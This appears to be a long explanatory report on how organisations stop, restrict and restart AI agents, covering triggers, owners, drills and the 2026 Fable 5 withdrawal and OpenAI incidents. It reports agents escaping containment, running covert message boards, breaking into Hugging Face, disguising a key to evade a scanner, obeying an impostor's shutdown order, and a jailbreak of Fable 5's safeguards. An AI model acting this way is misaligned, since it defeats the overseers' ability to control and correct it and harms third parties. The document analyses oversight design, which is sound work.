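In a 2022 study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green concluded, as Perez summarises it, that the policies make the use of algorithms look legitimate by promising a human check that people cannot perform. Similarly, a trigger's owner could answer every call within a minute and still be unable to tell a faulty order from a large one.

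Green's subject was broader than stopping an agent. Deciding whether a promotion explains tonight's orders is easier than deciding whether an algorithm has judged a person fairly. Even so, the stock agent's owner has to be surprisingly good. Suppose the owner recognises nine real faults in ten and wrongly stops the agent for one false alarm in ten. For an alert at 1 a.m., the average costs are:

- $150 for the faults that continue during the check
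- $285 for the faults that the owner misses, which run until 6 a.m.
- $48 for needless stops

With an owner most people would call competent, the total is $483, slightly more than the $480 cost of stopping at every alert with no owner. The testers in Anthropic's experiment would do far worse, because they let most of the dangerous commands through.

The retailer can improve this result by making each decision to continue expire after an hour, so that a fault the owner missed sets off a second alert. If the second check catches the fault, the average cost of missed faults falls from $285 to about $75. The retailer can also measure the owner's judgement by planting faults among the alerts, much as Reid and colleagues suggest for approval queues. If the owner misses many of them, the retailer should let the software decide and stop describing the owner as a safeguard.

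### Proving who gave the order

If an owner can stop an agent without asking anyone, so can an impostor whom the system mistakes for the owner. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test on Discord, a chat service where users can change their display names but keep a permanent user ID. A researcher who was not the agent's owner (the study's term for the person an agent works for) asked it for private information, and it refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris", the owner's name. The agent noticed that the user ID was not the owner's and refused again.

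The researcher next opened a private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record there of the earlier conversation, and it accepted the name without checking the ID. It obeyed an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the researcher administrative access.

Released software has had the same weakness. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that OpenClaw, a program for running agents, once checked users of the chat service Nextcloud Talk against an approved list by either permanent ID or display name. Anyone could pass by changing their display name to match an approved user's. The developers have since removed the display-name check.

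*Agents of Chaos* suggests giving the agent its owner's permanent ID, but notes that this works only on platforms that have such IDs. It describes cryptographic proof or a second factor, such as a code from the owner's phone, as more reliable. Keeping the shutdown switch outside the agent, in a control program that checks the owner's login and revokes the agent's credentials, is safer still. A stranger then cannot control the switch by persuading the agent in a chat.

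This also avoids relying on the agent to carry out the order. In another of the study's tests, a researcher got an agent to promise to leave a server, and its messages suggested that it felt obliged to. The agent announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it had no way to halt its own processing and replied whenever someone new addressed it. Its owner reversed the promise with a single message.

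Proving identity takes time, and an owner who has left a security key at home may fail the check during a real emergency. The check should therefore be stricter for orders that could do more harm if they were false. An ordinary staff login is enough to pause the stock agent, since a false order to pause would at worst cause a delay costing $600. Deleting the agent's files or letting it resume should require a second factor. If the owner cannot log in at all, the agent still stops by default when the time limit expires.

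### When the supplier can also stop the agent

The retailer runs the agent's software, but another company usually supplies the model. The supplier can cut off the model's output, and the retailer can revoke the ordering credential, so the two companies have to agree on which of them acts on each trigger.

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) argues that whoever receives something is responsible for deciding whether to accept it. Under this theory, the model's supplier is responsible for responding to a request, the company that assembled the agent is responsible for acting on the response, and the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent. This is one author's theory and has no legal force, but it fits how agents work, because the retailer's software can refuse any order that the model proposes.

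It fits less well when the supplier knows something that the retailer cannot see. If a model update makes stock agents at 50 companies order too much, the supplier may notice the pattern before any single customer does. But if it emails the retailer's account manager at 1 a.m. and the manager reads the message at 9 a.m., the agent keeps over-ordering for the five hours until the night's ordering ends, which costs the retailer $15,000. The supplier's warnings should ring the same phone as the retailer's own alerts.

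Customers also have little control over how widely a supplier stops its model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A retailer that relied on its supplier to stop one faulty agent might similarly lose all its agents, or have to wait while the supplier considered the effect on other customers.

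The retailer should own the trigger on its own orders, and the supplier should own any trigger on the model's behaviour across customers. If the contract lets either company stop the agent but requires neither to, each can wait for the other.

### Drills

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill" before an agent gets access to any real system. The organisation orders the agent to stop, then checks that it has lost its access and stopped all activity. The drill should include agents working as a team, because tests on single agents can miss what several do together.

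A stand-down drill begins with the stop order, so it omits detection, the alert and the decision, which took up nearly all of the 35 minutes in the online shop. A full drill starts with a planted fault and times every stage until the supplier's system refuses an order. The retailer can send the stock agent's false orders to a dummy supplier so that no goods move. The retailer should also occasionally revoke the live credential, since a copy of it may have different permissions.

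Suppose the first drill takes place at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The alert goes to the owner's old phone number. Five minutes later it reaches the deputy, who takes four minutes to find the right screen and then discovers that the login has expired. The software stops the agent at 15 minutes. Because the agent stopped on time, the drill would count as a success even though neither the owner nor the deputy stopped it. The retailer should therefore record the result of each stage separately.

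Some drills should come without warning, and in some the owner should deliberately not answer. Someone who answers in time in all ten of ten drills could still have a true failure rate as high as one in four. Testing the automatic stop is far less disruptive than waking a manager, so the retailer can repeat that test every week.

### A complete entry

The following entry covers the stock agent's trigger. A real one would also have the names and phone numbers for each shift.

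| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Orders above $40,000 in any 60 minutes, counted by the ordering system across the agent and all its sub-agents |
| Alert | A phone call that gives the total, the largest orders and tonight's promotions |
| Owner | The night stock manager named on the rota |
| Duty | Choose "stop" or "continue", and record the reason |
| Authority | May stop the agent without asking anyone; no penalty for an honest mistake |
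| Means | A personal login to the control program, tested at the start of each shift |
| Question to answer | Does a promotion or a buyer's note explain these orders? If unsure, stop |
| Deputy | The warehouse shift leader, called if the owner has not answered within 5 minutes, with the same powers |
| Response-time limit | 15 minutes from the first alert to a decision; a second alert or a handover to the deputy does not restart it |
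| Default on expiry | The control program stops the agent |
| Stop | Revoke the ordering credential, pause the agent and list the orders already sent |
| If the decision is "continue" | It lasts 60 minutes, after which the trigger can fire again |
| Others who may pause | Any buyer or warehouse employee; the owner then reviews the pause |
| Model supplier | Its warnings ring the owner's phone |
| Restart | The head of buying |
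| Accountable executive | The operations director, who approved the limit and the staffing |
| Last full drill | Date, time for each stage, and faults found |

The instruction to stop if unsure follows from the costs. A wrong decision to continue lets a real fault run for another 75 minutes, the hour before the next alert plus the second 15-minute check. That costs $3,750, compared with $600 for a needless stop. By the formula used for the refund agent, stopping is cheaper if the chance of a real fault is above 600 ÷ 4,350, or about 14%. If the owner learns nothing from the check, that chance is still 20%, so the agent should stop.

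## When stopping does harm, and who may restart

The stock agent's owner can stop it when in doubt, because a needless stop costs only $600 and staff can finish the orders by hand. Other agents are more dangerous to interrupt, such as one that moves a bank's customers to a new computer system. For each customer, it freezes the old account, copies the balance, opens the new account and redirects incoming payments. If someone revokes the agent's credentials just after the first step, that customer has no usable account.

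The bank may also lose track of which customers the agent had finished. If the agent kept that list only in its working memory, whoever takes over has to compare the two systems account by account and could copy some balances twice.

Other services may depend on the agent or on the model behind it. Anthropic withdrew its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. Everyone who then selected that model in the agent chat on GitLab, a platform for software developers, got an error and had to choose another model by hand (GitLab's incident record *Duo*, 2026).

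### Shutting down in order

Shutting everything off at once can also do harm in a chemical plant. If a reaction gives off heat, cutting all power to the vessel stops the cooling, and the vessel may burst. Operators therefore cut off the feed first and keep the cooling on until the reaction dies down. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown, in which trained people must take the steps in the right order.

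J. J. Keller (2024), a publisher of compliance guides, reproduces the US rule for plants that handle hazardous chemicals. The plant's owner must write down the conditions that require an emergency shutdown and make qualified operators responsible for the shutdown, so that it happens safely and in time.

An orderly shutdown of the bank's agent would stop it from starting on new customers, finish or reverse its work on the current one, save the list of finished customers, and only then revoke its credentials. A control program outside the agent should take these steps.

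IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping a machine, called stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for robot arms. The software equivalents in the table are analogies and not part of the standard.

| Category | Machine | Equivalent for a software agent | Suitable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate loss of power | Revoke every credential and end the program, whatever step it has reached | An attacker is using the agent to copy customer data |
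| 1 | Controlled stop under power, then loss of power | Block new tasks, finish or reverse the current one, save the record, then revoke the credentials | The bank's agent has started copying balances wrongly |
| 2 | Controlled stop with the power left on | Pause the agent and leave its credentials active | Someone wants to check an odd but harmless action |

According to *Stop Category*, a glossary from the sensor maker wenglor, categories 0 and 1 are suitable in an emergency but category 2 is not. The same caution applies to agents, because a paused agent with active credentials can resume by mistake, and another program may be using the same credentials. The control program can make a pause safer by suspending the credentials while keeping the agent's state.

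The orderly part of a category 1 stop needs its own time limit. If the bank's agent normally takes 20 seconds per customer, the control program could wait 30 seconds and then revoke the credentials regardless. That might leave one customer with a frozen account, but a faulty agent could not postpone the stop by never finishing. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* describes a similar fallback. The robot's emergency button normally causes a category 1 stop, but most faults in the button's own safety function cause a category 0 stop.

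### An agent with no safe state

A safe state is a condition in which people can leave a system stopped without causing further harm. The bank's agent reaches one each time it finishes with a customer, but some agents never do.

Suppose a home-care company gives its clients an alarm button, and an agent sorts the calls at night. It receives 40 calls an hour, of which four are urgent. After a faulty update, it puts one in ten urgent calls in the queue for the morning. The company then misses an urgent call about every two and a half hours, but it would miss four an hour if it switched the agent off without a replacement.

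The company has to create a safe state in advance, for example by making the stop order divert every call to staff. If 40 calls come in each hour and each takes three minutes, that is two hours of work every hour, so at least two people have to be on duty. With only one, the queue would keep growing and urgent calls would be stuck in it.

Another option is to switch to a different model. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) records that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, ran customers' custom agents on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, after it lost Fable 5. The incident lasted nearly 19 days. A replacement model can fail without an error message, for example by skipping a tool the original would have used, so the company should test the replacement on the agent's real tasks in advance.

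### Restricting an agent instead of stopping it

Graded restriction removes an agent's abilities in steps. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guidance on the security of software identities, suggests read-only access, then a limited set of tools, then no access. A rate cap could be another step. The group argues that a kill switch can cause a second incident in a bank or hospital by interrupting a regulated process. Its argument draws on a blog post by Cerbos, which sells permission-control software.

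Check Point, a security company with its own product to promote, claims that a kill switch should be the last resort, according to the Finnish trade publication ETN. The exception is an agent that an attacker has hijacked, which Check Point would stop immediately and automatically. It considers hijacked agents much less common than over-eager ones, which use a forbidden tool or delete files to get past an obstacle. The company proposes comparing each planned action with the original task, blocking dangerous actions and offering the agent a safe alternative.

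In Check Point's own experiments, offering agents an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and they finished their tasks almost as often as they did without any protection. These were laboratory tests, so they are weak evidence of how a commercial product would perform.

Restricting an agent instead of stopping it works only if someone knows which ability is dangerous. A read-only agent can still leak what it reads, such as in its replies to customers. It may also try to get around the restriction, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it disguised a digital key to get past a scanner. A full stop is therefore the better choice if an attacker controls the agent, or if nobody can tell what has gone wrong and the agent has a safe state.

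In other cases the choice depends on what each measure costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose a phone company's agent answers customers and changes their contracts, and a fault would cost $100 a minute, mostly through wrong changes.

| Measure | Cost per minute | Harm prevented per minute if the fault is real |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | $5 | $90 |
| Full stop | $60 | $100 |

The comparison is the same as for pausing the refund agent before a review, except that the company pays for the measure here whether or not the alarm is true. A measure is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is true exceeds the measure's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. That threshold is about 6% for read-only access and 60% for a full stop, so the company can restrict the agent on evidence far too weak to justify a shutdown. Once the agent is read-only, a full stop would cost another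 $55 a minute and prevent at most another $10 of harm a minute, so it would not be worthwhile even if the fault were certain. If an attacker is instead reading customers' data through the agent, causing $2,000 of harm a minute, read-only access would prevent almost none of it, and a full stop would be worthwhile at a 3% chance that the alarm is true.

Restriction also gives people more time. If the phone company can tolerate a loss of $1,000, it has ten minutes to respond while the agent has full access. Read-only access reduces the harm from $100 to $10 a minute, which extends the limit to 100 minutes. Software could restrict the agent as soon as the alarm goes off, and the owner could use the extra time to find the cause. But if the restriction does not work, the agent could do $10,000 of harm in those 100 minutes, so the company has to test the restriction as thoroughly as a full stop.

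### What a wrongful stop costs

A wrongful stop halts an agent that was working properly. The organisation loses useful work until the restart and has to repair whatever the stop interrupted. Perez makes a similar point about escalators, where needlessly pressing the stop button can injure riders because the steps halt at once.

The time it takes to restart an agent often accounts for most of the cost of a mistaken shutdown. Suppose the trigger's owner at the phone company stops the agent completely and finds after 20 minutes that the alarm was false. The mistake costs $1,200 if the owner can restart the agent immediately, but $86,400 if the company's rules require a day of approvals first. Letting the agent run for those 20 minutes would have risked at most $2,000.

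With the quick restart, the owner should stop the agent first and check afterwards if the alarm is at least 60% likely to be true. With the slow restart, that threshold rises to about 99%, so an owner who hesitates is behaving sensibly. A quicker restart after false alarms would change the calculation, as would permission to restrict the agent first, but a promise not to punish honest mistakes would not.

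Frequent wrongful stops also lead people to bypass the safeguard. Check Point warns that users will try to get around security software that interrupts their work too readily. A salesperson whose agent stops twice a day might run another under a personal account, where the company could not stop it.

### Who may restart

Restarting a machine after an emergency stop takes a deliberate act. Techman Robot requires the user to confirm that no hazard remains before releasing the emergency button by hand. After a category 0 stop, a machine also has to return to its initial state, according to the trade publication Control Design.

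Returning to a known state matters for agents too, because a pause keeps the conversation that led to the problem. If an attacker planted an instruction in that conversation, the agent may keep following it when it resumes. After a suspected hijacking, the company should start a new session and give the agent only records that someone has checked.

Before a restart, someone should have found the cause, shown that the repair works on the input that caused the failure, and finished or reversed any interrupted work. A short run without errors is weak evidence that a rare fault is gone. If a fault spoils one contract change in 1,000, an unrepaired agent has a 37% chance of making 1,000 changes without a mistake, and a 5% chance of making 3,000. Replaying the cases that went wrong is a quicker test. The company can then restore the agent's abilities in steps, starting with read-only access and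 a low rate limit.

The person who stopped the agent should be able to restart it after a false alarm. If the trigger's owner at the phone company finds a harmless explanation at 3 a.m., requiring a second approval would add the delay that makes owners reluctant to stop agents. The owner should record the explanation so that someone can check it the next day.

If the fault was real, or nobody can explain the alarm, a second person should decide whether to restart the agent. The owner will be under pressure from waiting customers, and a restart is the fastest way to end the complaints. Some owners may instead keep an agent switched off to avoid admitting they were wrong to stop it. The second person also needs some independence. The head of buying, who restarts the stock agent, wants the orders to resume, so a developer should first confirm in writing that the repair works.

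An agent should stay stopped until someone approves its restart, but that decision needs a deadline too. Otherwise a wrongful stop can last for weeks because nobody has to review it.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it soon withdrew on the US government's order. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted organisations that defend against cyberattacks.

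Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. Times in the table are US Eastern.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
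| 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes run out |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written order |
| 9:59 p.m. | A developer's automated test loses access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The 90-minute figure comes from an unnamed source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and refers to the phone call. The written order took effect immediately. Willison (2026), a software developer, timed the cut-off with a program that sent Fable a short message about once a minute until it got an error. By that measure, the models went down about nine hours after the call and more than four and a half hours after the order. Officials count from an earlier point. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House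 To Act Against Anthropic's AI* relays a Politico report that they had spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

The order barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so the shutdown went further than the order's wording required, though apparently no further than the government intended. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the models would have to go offline, he phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

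The government argued that Anthropic had not taken a serious risk seriously. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that when he refused, they reluctantly imposed the controls, according to Fortune (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

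Anthropic argued that the evidence did not justify the stop. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and objects that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a law that sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix the problem.

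Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could produce the jailbreak's most serious result, a demonstration of how to exploit one weakness. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. These findings support Anthropic's claim about the harm shown so far, but they don't settle how much a later jailbreak might unlock in a model with much stronger hidden abilities. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

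The stop also did harm. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, warned that such a blunt restriction could slow software repairs and push people towards less visible workarounds.

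The models came back in stages. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and offered changes, but the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, judged the first changes inadequate, a US official told Axios. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

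Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government could limit it to organisations it trusted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations at any time. The new classifier is also a graded restriction, since it blocks one use of Fable and allows the rest. A cruder block on all security-related requests might have kept Fable online in the meantime, but the government doubted the safeguards that would have enforced it.

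Lutnick ordered the stop and approved the restart, though other agencies tested the repairs. The government had published no conditions for a restart when it issued the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by the time Lutnick approved the restart, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

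Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. With agreed scores, a government could state in advance how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, and what a repair must achieve before the model returns.

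## A test of the rules: OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic withdrew its models in June because a government ordered it to. A month later, OpenAI had to stop some of its own agents after they escaped their isolated test environment during internal security tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI wrote a new rule for stopping such agents, and a serious alert followed in September.

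### Warnings in May, a stop in July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, which their restrictions forbid |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage in an internal software service |
| 5 July | The security team opens an incident and begins repairs |
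| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and the agents get back onto the internet |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

The stop came about seven weeks after the first warning and eight days after the break-in. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the outage as a security problem in one service, so they blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' messages, but the agents set up a new board the same day.

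The team that saw the signs in May apparently had no clear duty to act on them. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI also discovered three other cases of unexpected behaviour on 25 May, so its staff were noticing problems at the time. A simple trigger, such as "any forbidden internet access stops the run", would have halted the run after the May sighting, even if nobody understood its wider meaning.

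Pressure to release models may have contributed. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees had warned top executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its tests of new models. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw messages from them raising the concern. A trigger agreed in advance helps here too, because nobody has to argue for a delay as a release date approaches.

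OpenAI already had programs that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that its newer monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI was using what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors. An earlier page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the tests.

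### The rule of 18 August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new rule. The rule covers tests and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores for its attempts) when the model uses tools and is at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model then in development, it covers any use of the model with tools.

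The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity every time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events. This arrangement applies the second check from the example of rare harmful actions several times. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

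If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it raises a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

| Interval | Limit in August |
|---|---|
| From the start of the bad behaviour until the monitor picks it up | None |
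| From then until the alert | 30 minutes, as an aim |
| From the page to the teams until their decision | 30 minutes |
| From the decision until the stop takes effect | None |

An agent could therefore act for an hour after the monitor first detected it without anybody missing a deadline. An hour is a long time for agents like those in July, one of which gave another agent six minutes to carry out a step of the attack.

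The first interval can be much longer. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes one case from 15 May that OpenAI discovered ten days later and another from 18 July that it discovered 22 days later. The new monitoring should shorten such delays, but the rule sets no maximum for them.

OpenAI had also used a 30-minute figure before August. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that an earlier monitor flagged misbehaviour by the company's coding agents within 30 minutes. Flagging misbehaviour does not stop an agent, so this figure can be compared only with the second row of the table.

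On 26 August OpenAI clarified that the teams' 30 minutes start when the page goes out, so an unanswered page does not postpone the deadline.

### The burden of proof

Under the August rule, whoever wants the activity to continue has to show that it is harmless. If the responders spend half an hour on an alert and estimate only a 10% chance of a real breach, they still have to pause the activity, because they have not conclusively shown that the alarm is false.

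This is stricter than OpenAI's July rule for long-running sessions, which, according to IT Brief UK, let the user decide whether a paused session should continue. The user didn't have to meet a fixed standard of proof and probably wanted the task finished.

OpenAI did not give a percentage for "conclusively". If it means 99% certainty, the teams must pause whenever the chance of a real breach is above 1%. By the formula used for the refund agent, a 1% threshold makes sense if a real breach would do at least 99 times as much harm as a needless pause. A break-in at another company could well be that harmful. Cheating on a test without leaving the isolated environment probably isn't, which is a good reason to reserve this standard for the most serious alerts.

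Alarm fatigue could make responders less strict, so that they start to call an alarm conclusively false because it looks like the last 20. OpenAI could check for this by requiring a written reason for each decision to continue and having someone from outside the three teams review a sample of those reasons.

The two rules also differ in when the pause comes. The July monitor paused the session before a person reviewed it, whereas the August rule allows a suspected breach to continue for up to 30 minutes during the review. Cost may be the reason, since pausing one employee's session costs little and a large training run ties up many processors. If, for example, a paused run wasted $20,000 an hour and 20 false alarms a month each took half an hour to clear, pausing at every alert would cost $200,000 a month. But a single half-hour of uninterrupted hacking could do more damage than that.

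### A default that needs somebody to act

The August rule calls for a pause by default when the time limit expires, but OpenAI described no timer that would impose one. If all three teams missed the page, or were still arguing after 30 minutes, the agent would keep running.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI immediately halts the flagged process if the teams cannot clear the alert within 30 minutes, but OpenAI had written only that it expected the teams to pause it. Eight days later, the company described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as an "end goal".

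### Three teams and no named owner

Each of the three teams paged brings different knowledge. Security engineers should be able to tell whether the agent has crossed a boundary, and safety staff can interpret its reasoning. The researchers know what the run was supposed to do, but they also have the most to lose from a pause.

The rule does not specify what happens if the teams disagree. Suppose each team, judging separately, recognises nine in ten real breaches and mistakes one in ten false alarms for a real breach.

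| Who can order the pause | Real breaches that continue | False alarms that lead to a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Any one team | 0.1% | 27% |
| Only all three teams together | 27% | 0.1% |

The burden of proof favours the first arrangement, because an alarm is hardly "conclusively" false while one team still believes it is real. In practice the teams would talk to each other and make some of the same mistakes, so both 0.1% figures are optimistic.

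When an alert pages three teams, each may also wait for the others to act. Naming one owner solves this problem. In its August report on the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve its restart, but it did not publish the names or roles. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Either could be accountable for the rule as a whole but is unlikely to be awake for every alert.

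OpenAI could keep the three teams and still have an owner. Any of the teams could pause the run, but only the security engineer on duty could declare the alarm false. If that engineer didn't respond, the run would pause automatically.

### Two and a half hours on 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in a training run that OpenAI had meant to keep offline made limited contact with an outside service. *Durum ciddi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, gives the times from OpenAI's report.

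| Time | Event | Minutes since the contact |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The agent receives a reply from outside | 0 |
| 10:02 | The monitor raises an alert | 12 |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledges the alert | 15 |
| 12:34 | Someone stops the run by hand | 164 |

The monitor worked well. It raised the alert 12 minutes after the contact, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The other 149 minutes, about 91% of the total, passed after a person had seen the alert, so a faster detector would have made almost no difference.

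The delay came from confusion about an automatic stop. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports OpenAI's explanation that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left people unsure whether it should have stopped. OpenAI had evidently added an automatic stop for this run, although its August rule made people responsible for stopping runs.

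An automatic stop that fails can be worse than none, because people may rely on it. A reviewer who sees the run continue might conclude the software has judged it harmless. Another might assume the software has already stopped the run and move on to investigating it. An alert that showed whether the run was still going would make both mistakes less likely. A failed stop could also be a trigger. If a run was still producing output one minute after the software should have halted it, the owner would get a second page with an instruction to stop it by hand.

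OpenAI's customers could make a similar mistake, because setting up an alert does not switch on automatic stopping, as OpenAI warns developers.

### Whether the 30-minute limit applied

The September alert probably fell under the August rule. DonanımHaber and Yeniçağ's article *OpenAI'ın yapay zekaları DNS protokolü üzerinden internete sızdı* both report that it was rated P0, the level to which the 30-minute limit applies. Mediafax confirms that P0 is OpenAI's label for highest-priority incidents. The agent was also using tools in a training run that scored its behaviour, which is the kind of work the rule covers.

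Still, none of these accounts establishes that the limit applied. They do not place the model above or below the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they do not report that OpenAI acknowledged missing a deadline.

If the limit did apply, it expired at 10:32, and the run continued for another two hours. The alarm was correct, so the teams could not have shown that it was false. If the limit did not apply, a training run could set off OpenAI's most serious alert with no deadline for a response. In both cases, the fix is essentially a timer that stops the run when the 30 minutes are up, whatever the responders believe about the other safeguards.

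The alert was partly luck. OpenAI's later review found earlier attempts of the same kind, according to DonanımHaber. The monitor had sometimes dismissed them because the agent appeared to have failed, and a separate network detector did not cover that training environment. An agent that tries to escape and fails is still misbehaving, so the trigger should count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

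OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the contact, and has begun testing its chain of alerts. A full drill before September might have exposed the confusion.

### Pausing the whole programme

OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop one run, but it also halted much of its research on three occasions.

| Pause | What stopped | What had to happen before work resumed |
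|---|---|---|
| Straight after the July incident | Research runs in which the most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A separate check of each type of work |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for release | Stronger isolation, attack tests and wider monitoring |
| After 20 September | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attack tests |

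The first two were part of the same response, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts September's as the second pause in three months. None of them stopped the whole company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued in August, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. The September pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

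A broad pause is useful when nobody knows which run is dangerous. In July the agents had shared what they learned across separate tests, so stopping one test would have left agents in the others able to use it. A broad pause also stops harmless work. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and it moved safety work to the new, better isolated environments first so that work could resume before the rest.

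OpenAI did not restart the run from 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a fresh run with better alignment training. The scoring in the old run had correctly penalised the behaviour, as Business Standard notes, so OpenAI could not attribute the behaviour to a faulty reward and continue.

When OpenAI announced the September pause, it published the conditions for ending it, which the US government had not done when it ordered Anthropic's models offline. But OpenAI also judged whether it had met those conditions, and it wanted its research to resume. The restart would have been more convincing if an outside tester had agreed that the conditions were met.

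### How Control Room stops a job

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central switch for its research computers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment. The job's code asks Control Room for an identifier, which ties the job to an approved safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough to do).
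2. The code attaches this identifier to every request it sends to a model.
3. Before answering, the inference engine, which is the model together with the processors that run it, asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If it does, the engine produces the output and returns it to the job.
5. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring program sends an order to Control Room, which marks the identifier as stopped.
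6. At the next check Control Room refuses permission, and the engine produces nothing more for that job.

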